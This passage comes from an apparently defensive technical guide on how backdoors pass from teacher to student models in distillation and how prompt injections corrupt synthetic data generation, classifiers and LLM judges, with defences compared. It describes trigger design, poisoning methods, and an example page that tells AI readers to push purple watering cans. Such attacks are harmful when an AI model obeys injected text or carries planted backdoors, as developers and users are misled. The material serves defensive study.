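| Probabilities, ordinary questions | 57.5 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 75.2 |
| Text, number lists | 1.1 | 2.1 | 29.4 | 75.1 |
| Probabilities, number lists | 5.0 | 9.9 | 28.2 | 74.7 |

Students trained on the teacher's text learned the benchmark knowledge about as well as those trained on its probabilities, but they picked up essentially none of the backdoor. When the trigger was present, students trained on probabilities refused 57.5 per cent of requests on average, ranging from 19 per cent for the smaller Qwen student to 85.5 per cent for the larger Gemma one. Without the trigger, they refused only 4 to 6 per cent, so they had learned to respond to the trigger rather than to refuse more often in general.

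The benchmark gains are less certain than the backdoor results. The GPQA test has 198 questions, so a gain of five points means about ten more correct answers, and most of the results come from a single training run. The GPQA teachers had also trained on the test questions, so their students' gains reflect leaked answers more than improved skill. But the ARC-Challenge teachers had trained only on that benchmark's separate training questions. The smaller Qwen student scored 57.3 per cent on ARC-Challenge after learning from such a teacher's text, compared with 49.2 per cent when the teacher lacked that training.

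A developer looking for the backdoor could easily have missed it. The teachers had learned to refuse in one fixed sentence, but the students reworded it, so a search for that sentence in their answers found nothing, even where 85.5 per cent of the answers were refusals. Some students also gave a plausible excuse, such as calling the trigger a typing mistake, which a tester could take for sensible handling of a badly written request.

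### Why the text holds so little of the backdoor

The previous section's formula for a teacher's rate of bad answers also works for backdoors if q is the trigger exposure, a is the attack success rate and b is the false trigger rate. If none of D's 25,000 prompts contains the trigger and the false trigger rate is 0.01 per cent, two or three answers will show the planted behaviour. If 2 per cent of the prompts contain the trigger and the attack success rate is 90 per cent, about 450 answers will show it.

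Probabilities can reveal what the answers don't, because a sampled answer is only one draw from everything the teacher might have written. When the teacher writes a token y, text distillation pushes the student's score for y up in proportion to 1 − S(y), and pushes the score for every other token v down in proportion to S(v). Averaged over many draws from the teacher, the push on each token is

T(v) − S(v)

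Training on text sampled from the teacher has the same effect on the student, on average, as training on the teacher's probabilities. Probability distillation applies this average update at every position without sampling, while training on text approximates it one sample at a time.

Suppose a word faintly related to the trigger raises the chance that the teacher begins its answer with "Sorry" from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. In 1,000 prompts containing such a word, the teacher will probably begin with "Sorry" once or not at all. A person reading the answers would notice nothing, and a student trained on them would learn almost nothing about the connection. But if the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, the tenfold increase is present in all 1,000 examples.

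Benchmark knowledge passes to the student more easily than a backdoor because it doesn't depend on a trigger. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training on a benchmark shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions in its ordinary answers, so even sampled text contains plenty of evidence of that training. A backdoor barely changes the teacher's behavior when the trigger is absent.

### Why triggers made of common words survive

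De Muri and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, first tested six backdoors that other researchers had designed without distillation in mind. Each made a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests. They distilled the teachers' probabilities into clean copies of Llama 2, using a popular public instruction dataset. No student's attack success rate exceeded 5.7 per cent, and for half of the backdoors it was no higher than the false trigger rate. These low rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because five of the six teachers responded to their own triggers less than 37 per cent of the time.

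Backdoor designers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody activates them by accident. These triggers appeared in about 1 per cent or less of the public instructions, so the student had little chance to learn their effects.

The researchers then considered an attacker who expects distillation and can guess roughly which prompts a developer will use. This attacker can build a trigger from several words that are each common but rarely appear together. The full trigger almost never occurs in the developer's prompts, so the teacher's answers look clean. But the individual words occur often, and each shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour. The student learns these shifts, and they add up when all the words appear together.

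An 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher passed a backdoor of this kind to a 3-billion-parameter student. The student complied with 23.9 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 1.9 per cent when it was absent. A harmless version, which made the model answer in French, succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time. De Muri and colleagues also removed every prompt containing any of the trigger's words, then gradually put those prompts back. The student's backdoor grew stronger as they did so, and most of the effect came from prompts with just one of the words.

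They also tested attackers who wrongly guess which prompts the student will train on. The French backdoor still reached 50.2 per cent when the student trained on coding prompts, but only 13.4 per cent on recorded chatbot conversations and 10.6 per cent on mathematics. The evidence is thinner for harmful requests. When the trigger was present, students trained on the code and conversation prompts complied with 8.9 and 7.8 per cent of these requests, no more than students of a clean teacher did without any trigger.

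A developer's own training settings also affect the risk. In fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few weights, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised the attack success rate from 22.9 to 48.2 per cent, while the student's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 60 to 58 per cent. Even without an attacker, students that learned mathematics from a clean teacher complied with about 20 per cent of harmful requests, roughly twice the rate of students that trained on other prompts.

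A backdoor can pass to the student even when its trigger is rare. Three of the four triggers that Mansurov and colleagues used were an odd word and two arbitrary numbers, and students trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary questions still learned these backdoors at an average rate of 22 per cent. Their teachers responded to the triggers almost every time, and refusing may be easier to learn than helping with a harmful request. This could explain why they found more transfer than De Muri and colleagues did with the older backdoors.

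### What happens when the student writes the answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, so there is no file of teacher-written answers to inspect. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied an attacker who publishes a teacher with a backdoor and gets the trigger into a small share of the developer's prompts, for example by offering a ready-made prompt set with the model. The attacker doesn't control the student's training or supply harmful answers for it.

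The researchers first trained teachers to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They used four teacher-student pairs from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest being a 32-billion-parameter teacher with an 8-billion-parameter student. Every teacher had an attack success rate of at least 85 per cent and a false trigger rate of at most 10 per cent. The students were ordinary chat models with their safety training intact.

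Each student then received about 10,000 prompts without answers. It wrote a reply of up to 128 tokens to each one, and the teacher gave its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in the reply. For a reply of n tokens, the loss is

Loss = (1/n) · Σₜ Σᵥ S(v | cₜ) · log( S(v | cₜ) / T(v | cₜ) ), averaged over prompts and the student's replies

The on-policy loss in the first section uses the teacher's probability only for the token the student wrote. This version compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token, which gives steadier guidance but requires access to all of the teacher's probabilities. For the question about Australia's capital, where the teacher's probabilities were 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the student's were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the loss is about 0.51.

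When 0.5 per cent of the prompts, or about 50, contained the trigger, the attack success rate in the students was between 31.7 and 71.7 per cent. The same share of D's 25,000 prompts would be 125. Fu and colleagues kept the total number of prompts fixed, so their experiment can't show whether the share of triggered prompts or their number matters more.

At 2 per cent exposure, success exceeded 60 per cent in several pairs and reached 89.2 per cent in one. Other behaviours also passed to the students. A trigger that made the model label positive reviews as negative worked more than 90 per cent of the time in every student, and one that made it write like a pirate worked 69 to 77 per cent of the time.

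The researchers repeated the training with three other methods for the teacher-student pair with the highest result, which used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles. All four methods used 2 per cent exposure and the same amount of training.

| Method | Who wrote the answers | What the student learned from | Attack success rate (%) | False trigger rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
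| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 |
| Text distillation | Teacher | Text only | 56.7 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 2.9 |
| Probability distillation | Teacher | Probabilities | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 2.9 |
| On-policy loss applied to fixed answers | Teacher | Probabilities | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 12.6 |

The margins of error are wide, but on-policy distillation is well ahead. Its loss function can't be the whole reason, because the same loss did no better than text distillation when the teacher wrote the answers. Having the student write the answers seems to matter, perhaps because the teacher's corrections then apply to text the student actually produces.

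Text distillation reached 56.7 per cent here, compared with about 1 per cent in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment. The obvious difference is that the prompts here contained the trigger, so the teacher wrote out the planted behaviour in full and the student could copy it. Sumit and colleagues, who put the trigger in 5 per cent of prompts, likewise found that text alone passed on much of a backdoor (62 per cent success in one family, against 95 per cent when the student also learned from probabilities). Text distillation does at least leave the harmful answers in the training file, where a filter or a reader could find them.

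### How a refusal can teach a student to comply

An on-policy student might occasionally write a harmful answer by chance, which the teacher's scores would then reinforce. To test whether this explained the transfer, Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful answer the students wrote and had the teacher score only the rest. The attack success rate still rose with exposure, much as before. Screening the student's answers during training would therefore not have stopped the backdoor.

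The cause is what the teacher's probabilities do to a refusal. Let q(v) be the probability that the teacher gives token v after a prompt with the trigger, and q₀(v) its probability after the same prompt in harmless wording. The change in the teacher's support for the token is

δ(v) = log( q(v) / q₀(v) )

Fu and colleagues show that the trigger adds an upward push on the student's score for v of

S(v) × ( δ(v) − average δ )

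where the average uses the student's own probabilities. Suppose that the reply can begin only with "No" or "Sure". The student gives these 0.95 and 0.05, as does the teacher without the trigger. With the trigger, the teacher reverses the two figures. Then δ is 2.94 for "Sure" and −2.94 for "No", and the average is −2.65. The push on "Sure" is 0.05 × (2.94 + 2.65), or about 0.28, and the push on "No" is −0.28. The student will almost certainly have written "No", a perfectly safe answer, and it still moves towards "Sure".

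The researchers confirmed the explanation by altering the teacher's probabilities. They paired each triggered prompt with an equivalent prompt without the trigger. In one version of the training, they replaced the teacher's log-probabilities for each prompt with the average across the pair, so the trigger made no difference to what the student learned. The gap between the student's behaviour with and without the trigger almost disappeared. In another version, they kept the difference between the two prompts' log-probabilities but flipped its direction in half of the pairs, so it no longer pointed consistently towards the planted behaviour. This weakened the gap and sometimes reversed it.

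### Comparing the original prompt with a reworded one

This explanation led to a defence that Fu and colleagues call difference-gated distillation. It first looks for uncommon words in each prompt, since the triggers in this experiment were uncommon words. A language model replaces them with synonyms, and a check confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. The student still answers the original prompt. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities twice, once for the original prompt and once for the reworded one.

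If the prompt's wording doesn't matter, the two sets of probabilities should be close. The method measures the distance between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical and at most about 0.69 when calculated with natural logarithms. The student learns from the probabilities for the reworded prompt where the distance is above a threshold, and from those for the original prompt elsewhere.

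With a threshold of 0.0025, the attack success rate in the Llama student fell from 89.2 to 15.0 per cent, and the false trigger rate fell from 15.8 to 5.0 per cent. An older method that deletes words that look out of place left an attack success rate of 30.8 per cent, and further training on clean data left a rate of 55.0 per cent.

The teacher's probabilities also change for harmless reasons when the wording changes, so a strict threshold discards some useful guidance along with the backdoor.

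| Threshold | Attack success rate (%) | Instruction-following score (%) | General-knowledge score (%) | School mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 24.3 |
| 0.0025 | 15.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 | 35.2 |
| 0.005 | 24.2 | 73.1 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 31.7 | 75.0 | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| 0.02 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 35.4 |

The mathematics scores vary too much between runs to show a trend, but the other two scores improve steadily as the defence becomes weaker. Lowering the threshold from 0.02 to 0.0025 reduced the instruction-following score by about seven points and the general-knowledge score by four.

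Fu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.0025 by looking at attack success rates. A real developer can't measure those rates because they don't know the trigger, so they would have to set the threshold by its effect on ordinary ability and hope it also stops the backdoor.

The defence also depends on finding the trigger among the uncommon words. The triggers that De Muri and colleagues built from common words would probably survive the rewording, as would triggers based on a topic or format. A teacher's maker who knew about the defence could train the backdoor to respond to synonyms too. The published test covers one pair of identical 3-billion-parameter models and one planted behaviour, and Fu and colleagues hardly examined long conversations. The method also needs a trustworthy model to do the rewording and a second set of teacher probabilities for every answer.

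### Backdoors that appear only in the student

All the teachers described so far would have misbehaved if a tester had happened to use the trigger. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces teachers with a dormant backdoor. Such a teacher responds correctly even when the trigger is present, but a student that learns from it on clean data responds wrongly to the trigger.

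The attacker here is the teacher's maker, who needs full control of the teacher's training but doesn't need to know how the developer will distil it. During training, the maker simulates a student and adjusts the teacher until it handles triggered inputs properly but the simulated student doesn't. Real students then tend to mishandle triggered inputs in the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested this only on image classifiers. On a standard set of small photographs, the main teacher gave the attacker's chosen answer for 1.5 per cent of triggered images. Its students gave it for 77.3 to 99.9 per cent, across three student designs and three ways of distilling. On a harder set with 50 classes of larger images, the teacher's rate was 2.1 per cent and the students' rates ranged from 53.0 to 92.0 per cent.

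Two established detectors failed to find the backdoor. One flagged nothing in two of the three teacher designs and, in the third, flagged two wrong classes and missed the real target. However, the attack lowered the teacher's accuracy enough that a buyer might notice. Compared with a clean model, the teacher was 1.7 points less accurate on the small photographs and 5.8 points less accurate on the larger ones. The attack was also difficult to carry out because it needed a specially prepared trigger. With a simple white patch instead, the students gave the attacker's answer at most 2.1 per cent of the time.

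Testing the teacher's behaviour can't reveal a dormant backdoor, even if the tester knows the trigger, because the teacher itself doesn't misbehave. A clean report from a hosting platform or an outside auditor therefore covers the teacher but not models trained on it. Chen and colleagues advise developers always to check the student for backdoors, however safe the teacher appears.

A student may learn a backdoor even when the teacher really is clean. In *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) left the teacher alone and poisoned the distillation data. They added images that each carried a trigger and were altered so that a clean teacher would misclassify them, and the student learned to connect the trigger with the mistake. Their work also covers only image classifiers. Either attack may work less well on language models, where simulating a student takes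 far more compute and a developer may use text alone. Still, the experiments show that, in principle, a clean test of the teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student.

### Weighing usefulness against exposure

The table lists what each form of distillation requires and offers, along with its backdoor results. The results for prompts without the trigger come from Mansurov and colleagues, and those for 2 per cent exposure come from Fu and colleagues. The two teams planted different behaviours in different models, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

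| Form | What it requires | Main advantage | Attack success with no triggered prompts | Attack success with 2% triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text distillation | The teacher's answers | Works with any teacher, and people can read and filter the answers before training | About 1% | 56.7% |
| Probability distillation | The teacher's probabilities and normally a shared vocabulary | More information from each answer | 57.5% for the best trigger, 31% on average | 61.7% |
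| On-policy distillation | A teacher that scores the student's answers throughout training | Corrects the mistakes the student actually makes | No reported figure | 89.2% |

Text is the safest of the three when the developer can't inspect the teacher. A student trained on text may also be nearly as capable, since students in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment learned about as much benchmark knowledge from text as from probabilities. That was a narrow test on small models, so a developer who expects a large benefit from probabilities should measure it on their own task before accepting the extra risk.

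A developer could also collect and filter text from the outside teachers A, B, C and D, train the student on it, and then use their own model for on-policy distillation. The outside teachers would contribute knowledge without supplying probabilities, and the developer would control the training of the model that scores the student. But if that model had learned from the same outside teachers, it could carry their faults into the scoring.

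The source of the prompts matters in every case. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests of text distillation, keeping the trigger out of the prompts removed nearly all of the transfer. A developer can't search for an unknown trigger, but they can refuse prompt sets from the teacher's publisher, and write their own prompts or take them from sources the publisher is unlikely to have influenced. This gives less protection when the student learns from probabilities, because almost any collection of prompts will contain parts of a trigger made of common words.

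## Keeping injected instructions out of data generation

Developers who write their own prompts still tend to include other people's text, such as web pages, any of which may contain a prompt injection.

### Why a generator can mistake a page for its orders

A language model receives its whole input as a single sequence of tokens. Tags mark which part is the developer's instruction and which part is a document, and companies train their models to follow instructions only from the right parts. But the tags are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that the model will do so. Programmers can close a similar weakness in databases by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no separate channel for data. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no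 security boundary inside a prompt.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated how models represent the different parts of their input. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal signals. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included some of a model's private reasoning.

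With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent when the researchers removed every tag, and 85 per cent when they wrapped the whole conversation in the tag for a user's message. The model had evidently recognised the reasoning by its style, with little regard to the tags. The same kind of measurement predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools such as a command line) leak private data, injected text succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest.

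Data generation makes the problem harder because a teacher that rewrites a page has to read it closely and carry its content into the answer. Many useful pages, such as recipes, manuals and exam papers, also consist largely of instructions, which the developer wants the teacher to work on rather than skip.

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, most ordinary poison failed because hardly any prompts touched the poisoned subject. An injection also avoids this problem, because the instruction is in the page itself and can take effect whenever the developer uses that page, whatever the prompt is about.

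### One page, three routes

Suppose a gardening site publishes a guide to watering houseplants. The page contains an instruction near the end for any AI system reading it to praise the page and recommend purple watering cans. A developer gives the page to teacher A and asks for ten questions and answers about plant care.

Teacher A may obey the injected instruction and recommend purple watering cans in several answers, and the student learns to do the same. If the developer keeps only the questions and answers, the injected instruction never enters the training set, so a search for suspicious instructions in the finished data will find nothing. A reader can still see the recommendations, but would have to question why they keep coming up.

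Or A may ignore the request but copy the sentence from the page into one of its answers. The developer passes the answers to an LLM judge, which reads the request for praise and gives full marks to a poor answer. The same could happen with a model that rewrites the answers, or with an agent that tests code by running it. In each case, the next model follows instructions in the teacher's output. A malicious teacher could also write such a sentence itself, without copying it from a web page.

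The remaining route affects the student's behaviour after release. Suppose the developer wants the student to learn to answer questions about documents, so includes the gardening page in each training prompt. If A obeyed the sentence, the student sees a document that contains an instruction, followed by an answer that carries it out. From enough examples like this, a student can learn to obey instructions in documents generally, including documents from other people on unrelated subjects.

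### Training a model to obey embedded text

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, measured how much training can increase a model's tendency to follow injected instructions. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 100 in which the preferred answer followed an embedded instruction and ignored the original one. They then tested the models on 49 pairings of an assigned task with an injected one, drawn from everyday tasks such as summarising and spotting spam. Their stricter score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the model does the injected task correctly and does not do the assigned one.

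When Llama 3 8B learned from pairs of better and worse answers, its score rose from 0.37 after clean training to 0.70 after poisoned training. Poisoning had a smaller effect on the same model under plain fine-tuning on written answers, which is closer to text distillation, and raised the score from 0.54 to 0.65. For GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned the same way on another dataset, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.60.

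Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama scored 63.6 per cent after poisoned training and 63.4 per cent after clean training. Shao and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for backdoor triggers in each incoming prompt. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on clean inputs, it caught at most a quarter of the injected prompts sent to the fine-tuned Llama model. The poisoned model has no single fixed trigger to find, as a conventional backdoor does, because it was trained to respond to a general pattern that can take many forms.

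Shao and colleagues deliberately wrote the bad examples, which made up one in eleven of the training examples. A developer whose teacher occasionally follows instructions injected into a web page would end up with a much smaller share. A ready-made dataset for document tasks is probably the greater danger, because its publisher can choose how many bad examples to include.

"Virtual prompt injection" is a form of data poisoning, despite its name. The term comes from the 2024 paper *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, listed in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). In this attack, someone poisons a model's fine-tuning data so that, on a chosen subject, the model behaves as though the user had added an extra instruction. The instruction is "virtual" because it never appears in the prompt. A developer who inspects every page and prompt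 for injected text during generation won't find the attack, because the harm is already in the model's weights.

### How a safety classifier learned to block harmless questions

The clearest experiment on injection into data generation concerns a safety classifier, a model that reads each query to a chatbot and blocks those it rates as harmful. The classifier needs frequent updates because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past such safeguards. In one update method, called rapid response, a generator model writes variations on each new jailbreak that gets through. The developer labels them all unsafe and trains the classifier on them alongside harmless queries. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses this framework in its own safeguards. They tested a research version of it.

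The attacker needs no special access and submits jailbreaks to the service as any user could. This gives the attacker control over a few of the references, which are the reported jailbreaks the generator works from. The attacker can add text to these references, but a judge model must still find each one harmful and aimed at its original goal, or the developer would never use it. The attacker can't change the harmless queries, the labels or the way the classifier trains.

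The added text makes the generator write harmless queries of a kind the attacker has chosen. Because the pipeline labels all of the generator's output as unsafe, these queries enter the training set as examples of attacks.

The number of poisoned examples is

references controlled × examples written per reference × share of injections that work

The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them written by the generator and half harmless queries from real users. With 18 poisoned references and about three examples from each, the attacker gets at most 54 poisoned examples, or roughly 1 per cent of the set. The true share was lower, because some injections failed. (In their impact statement, Huang and colleagues put the multiplication at hundreds of examples from one input, but in their experiment it was about three.)

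That much poisoning was enough to make the classifier nearly useless for the kind of query the attacker chose. When the attacker targeted multiple-choice questions, the classifier wrongly blocked 100 per cent of them. It also blocked 100 per cent of harmless questions in JSON, HTML and YAML when the attacker targeted those formats, and 90.5 per cent of questions in plain text. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none.

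The attacker could also target a subject. Wrongful blocking reached 98 per cent for professional law and 96 per cent for econometrics, but only 47 per cent for school biology. It averaged 4.7 per cent across the subjects the attacker did not target, so a developer checking only the overall rate of blocked queries might not notice for some time. The service's operator would lose business in one field, or a rival the attacker had named would disappear from the chatbot's answers.

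Huang and colleagues attribute the result to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a superficial feature that happens to go with a label. The 54 examples all reinforce the same false association, much as the 25 adverts did in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues also showed that an attacker with the same access can make the classifier miss harmful queries, up to 96 per cent of them in one test.

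The classifier learned to label text rather than write it, so it was not a student in the usual sense. But the generator worked like any teacher model that expands a few seed examples into many. The pipeline wrongly treated every output as a variation on the seed examples.

### Screening the references

Huang and colleagues tested a screening model that inspected each reference before the generator saw it. It missed 10.3 per cent of the poisoned references overall, and 24.1 per cent of those that imitated coding tasks. It also flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean references. At the overall miss rate, about two of the attacker's 18 references would get through and yield six poisoned examples. The test covered only the screen, so it doesn't show how much harm six examples would do to the classifier.

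The screen is supposed to remove only the injected part of a flagged reference, but it deleted everything in 35 per cent of correctly flagged cases and left pieces of the injection behind in 56 per cent. Only about 9 per cent were usable afterwards. A developer with plenty of seed text should probably discard flagged pages. Discarding is harder to justify in rapid response, where a genuine new jailbreak may be rare and worth keeping.

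The screen followed a published method called PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether a text contains an injection. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PromptArmor missed 45.9 per cent of injections on average across eight collections, with a range of 12 to 93 per cent. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a version using the small model Qwen3-8B flagged only 21 to 32 per cent of attacks. Its clean-up step could match the suspicious passage to the original text in under 1 per cent of flagged cases, because the model had paraphrased the passage instead of quoting it.

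Zou and colleagues built a detector that uses a model's internal signals instead of asking it a question. It runs a text through an open model and feeds the signals at the last token to a simple classifier to detect whether the text contains an instruction. The detector missed 1.4 per cent of injections and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of clean texts, and it remained effective when they attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked.

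This looks much better than asking a model for its opinion, but the detector looks for instructions, and its clean training texts were mostly encyclopaedia passages and short pieces of data. A recipe or an exam paper is full of harmless instructions. A developer would need to measure false alarms on their own seed text before relying on it. (In rapid response the difficulty is worse still, because every reference is an instruction, and a harmful one.)

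### Generators that resist injection

Huang and colleagues' other defence replaced the generator with Meta-SecAlign, a version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign receives untrusted data in a separate message type and is fine-tuned on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does the assigned task over the one that obeys the injection. In the attack on questions about professional law, switching to this model cut wrongful blocking from 98 per cent to 0.

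Huang and colleagues wrote the text for their attack by hand and kept it fixed. They call the attack a lower bound because a stronger attacker would probably do better. An adaptive attacker tries one wording after another, observes how the defended model responds, and keeps improving the most promising version. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that such attackers bypassed most of 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

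*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign's training method directly and developed an improved one. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on a set of instruction-following tasks. An adaptive attack counts as successful on a task if any of its attempts works.

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign's method | SecPO with stronger training attacks |
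|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wordings | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Adaptive, evolutionary search, up to 800 attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Adaptive, tree search, up to 800 attempts | 100.0 | 90.1 | 12.5 |
| Adaptive, specially trained attacker model, 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |

A model defended with Meta-SecAlign's method resists almost all attacks that use fixed wordings, but almost none from an attacker who adapts. The 0 per cent result in the classifier experiment also comes from fixed wordings, so it doesn't show how well the same generator would resist an adaptive attacker.

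The gap isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest attack success rate against each defence on one small model. Averaged across defences, that rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. Defences can also be weaker on unfamiliar data, even when the attacks aren't adaptive. In a *LocalAlign* (2026) test using questions about scientific papers, simple attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 45 per cent of the time. This matters for data generation, which may draw on every kind of web page.

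An attacker who plants text on a web page normally can't watch a developer's pipeline, which makes it harder to adapt the text. But if anyone can download the generator model, the attacker can test different versions privately and publish only the one that worked. The small open models that Niklaus and colleagues found good enough for rephrasing are easy to test on.

Two changes account for the improvement in the last column. Meta-SecAlign's training rewards the model for ignoring an injection but also holds it close to its original, undefended behaviour on the same injected text, which is the behaviour it needs to lose. SecPO uses a different target:

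new model's answers to the page with the injection = original model's answers to the page without it

The trainers insert the injections themselves, so they always have the clean page for comparison. The other change is that, for each training example, a second model tried up to 240 wordings of the attack against the model being trained, which then learned from the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers published the examples, so others can train on them without repeating the search. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks stayed within a point of the undefended model's.

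Attacks still succeed on 13 per cent of tasks, and a few successes may be enough in data generation. Even so, a developer who can run their own generator has good reason to choose one with this kind of training.

### When the injected text reaches a judge

LLM judges need separate attention because their marks determine which answers are used to train the student. Suppose the four teachers produce 100,000 candidate answers, 500 of which contain an injected instruction that makes the judge give them top marks. If the developer keeps the 10,000 answers with the highest marks, all 500 remain, and filtering raises their share from 0.5 to 5 per cent.

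Some LLM judges are very easy to influence. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-4.1 marked 100 school essays with and without an inserted demand for the top grade. The demand raised every essay's mark by at least 2 points out of 27, and by 6.43 points on average.

Some models resist injected instructions much better than others. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models review 898 research papers, then repeated the reviews with an instruction in each paper that software could read but people couldn't see. Among papers that had scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the scores of about 76 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash and 9.5 per cent with GPT-5.4. It raised 71 per cent of those papers to 8 or above with Gemini, and under 2 per cent with GPT.

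More recently, Subramanian (2026) compared judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* by asking each to choose the better of two answers, with a note to the evaluator added at the end of the worse one. The note reversed 0.4 to 2.3 per cent of correct verdicts by Claude and GPT models, but 77.3 per cent of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

The comparison included 14 "decision models", cheap systems that return a probability for each option without writing text. Five of them were about as resistant as the large models. In the other nine, the note reversed between 16.7 and 49.0 per cent of correct verdicts. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, was also among the most accurate on clean text, so a developer can't infer resistance from accuracy. Public rankings of these models predicted their accuracy as judges but don't measure resistance to injection.

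Even the best figures come from a single fixed note, and the results for generators suggest that an attacker who adapts would produce worse results. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes earlier work in which short phrases, found by experimenting on small models, also raised the scores given by much larger judges. An attacker may therefore not need access to the judge a developer uses.

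### Designing the generation step

The first step is to separate data from instructions. The seed text should go in its own message, under whatever tag the model's maker provides for untrusted material, and never inside the developer's instruction. The same applies to the answers that a judge reads. Developers who train their own generator can also build this separation into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) does this by rotating the numerical vector that stands for each data token. The model then represents instructions and data differently from the start, which improved its resistance to injection even without special safety training.

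Starting a new conversation for each page also helps. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Meta-SecAlign resisted every injection that called for immediate action, but 11.8 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instruction was to wait for a later message. By then the instruction was part of the conversation's history, which a new conversation does not carry over.

Developers should also compare the text their software extracts with the page as a person would see it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that one reviewing system resisted injections partly because it received each paper as images as well as text, and the injected words did not appear in the images. None of these measures is fully reliable. A model may still follow a sentence that sounds like an order, and comparing the two versions won't reveal an injection that is visible on the page.

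A generator only has to read a page and write text, so it can also do without web access, a command line, passwords or the ability to change files. Chen, Peng and colleagues mention a real case in which a coding agent read the title of a bug report and then ran code chosen by the person who wrote it. The UK's cyber security centre advises developers to treat language models as "confusable deputies" and to limit what a compromised output can do, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. Restricting the generator's access protects the developer's computers and accounts, but not the student, because the attacker may only want a bad training example, which the generator can write without any of that access.

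A developer can also constrain the output format, for example by requiring five questions with one short answer each, and reject anything with extra fields or stray remarks. This would catch outputs that don't follow the task or that include a message to the judge. Strict formats need not make the data worse. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, students trained on structured rewrites, such as tables, scored between 14.30 and 15.31, compared with 13.77 for the best collection of ordinary web text. Because variety also helps, several strict formats are probably better than one.

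However, a format check can't assess what the answers say. A short answer can still mention the purple watering can, and the harmless queries in the classifier experiment were well formed. The injected note also changed many of the decision models' verdicts, even though their output is restricted to probabilities.

The developer therefore has to check that each output answers the task the generator received. In the classifier experiment, the generator was supposed to write variations on a jailbreak but wrote ordinary questions about law. Comparing each output with its reference would probably have exposed most of these questions.

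Such checks are weaker when the injection stays close to the task. Zou and colleagues note that methods that detect a change of task may fail if the injected instruction asks for a wrong answer to the right question. These injections are also hard for generators to resist. In 481 tests of agents where the injection resembled the assigned task, attacks succeeded 58.8 per cent of the time against the undefended model, 55.1 per cent against Meta-SecAlign's method and 12.3 per cent against SecPO.

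An injection can also mislead a language model that does the checking. Narrow questions help somewhat. When Subramanian replaced the choice between two answers with a list of yes-or-no questions about each one, the injected note reversed fewer verdicts in eight of the nine vulnerable models. Developers should also add harmless test notes to some answers and measure how often their own judge follows them. Filtering the finished data may catch some of what these checks miss.

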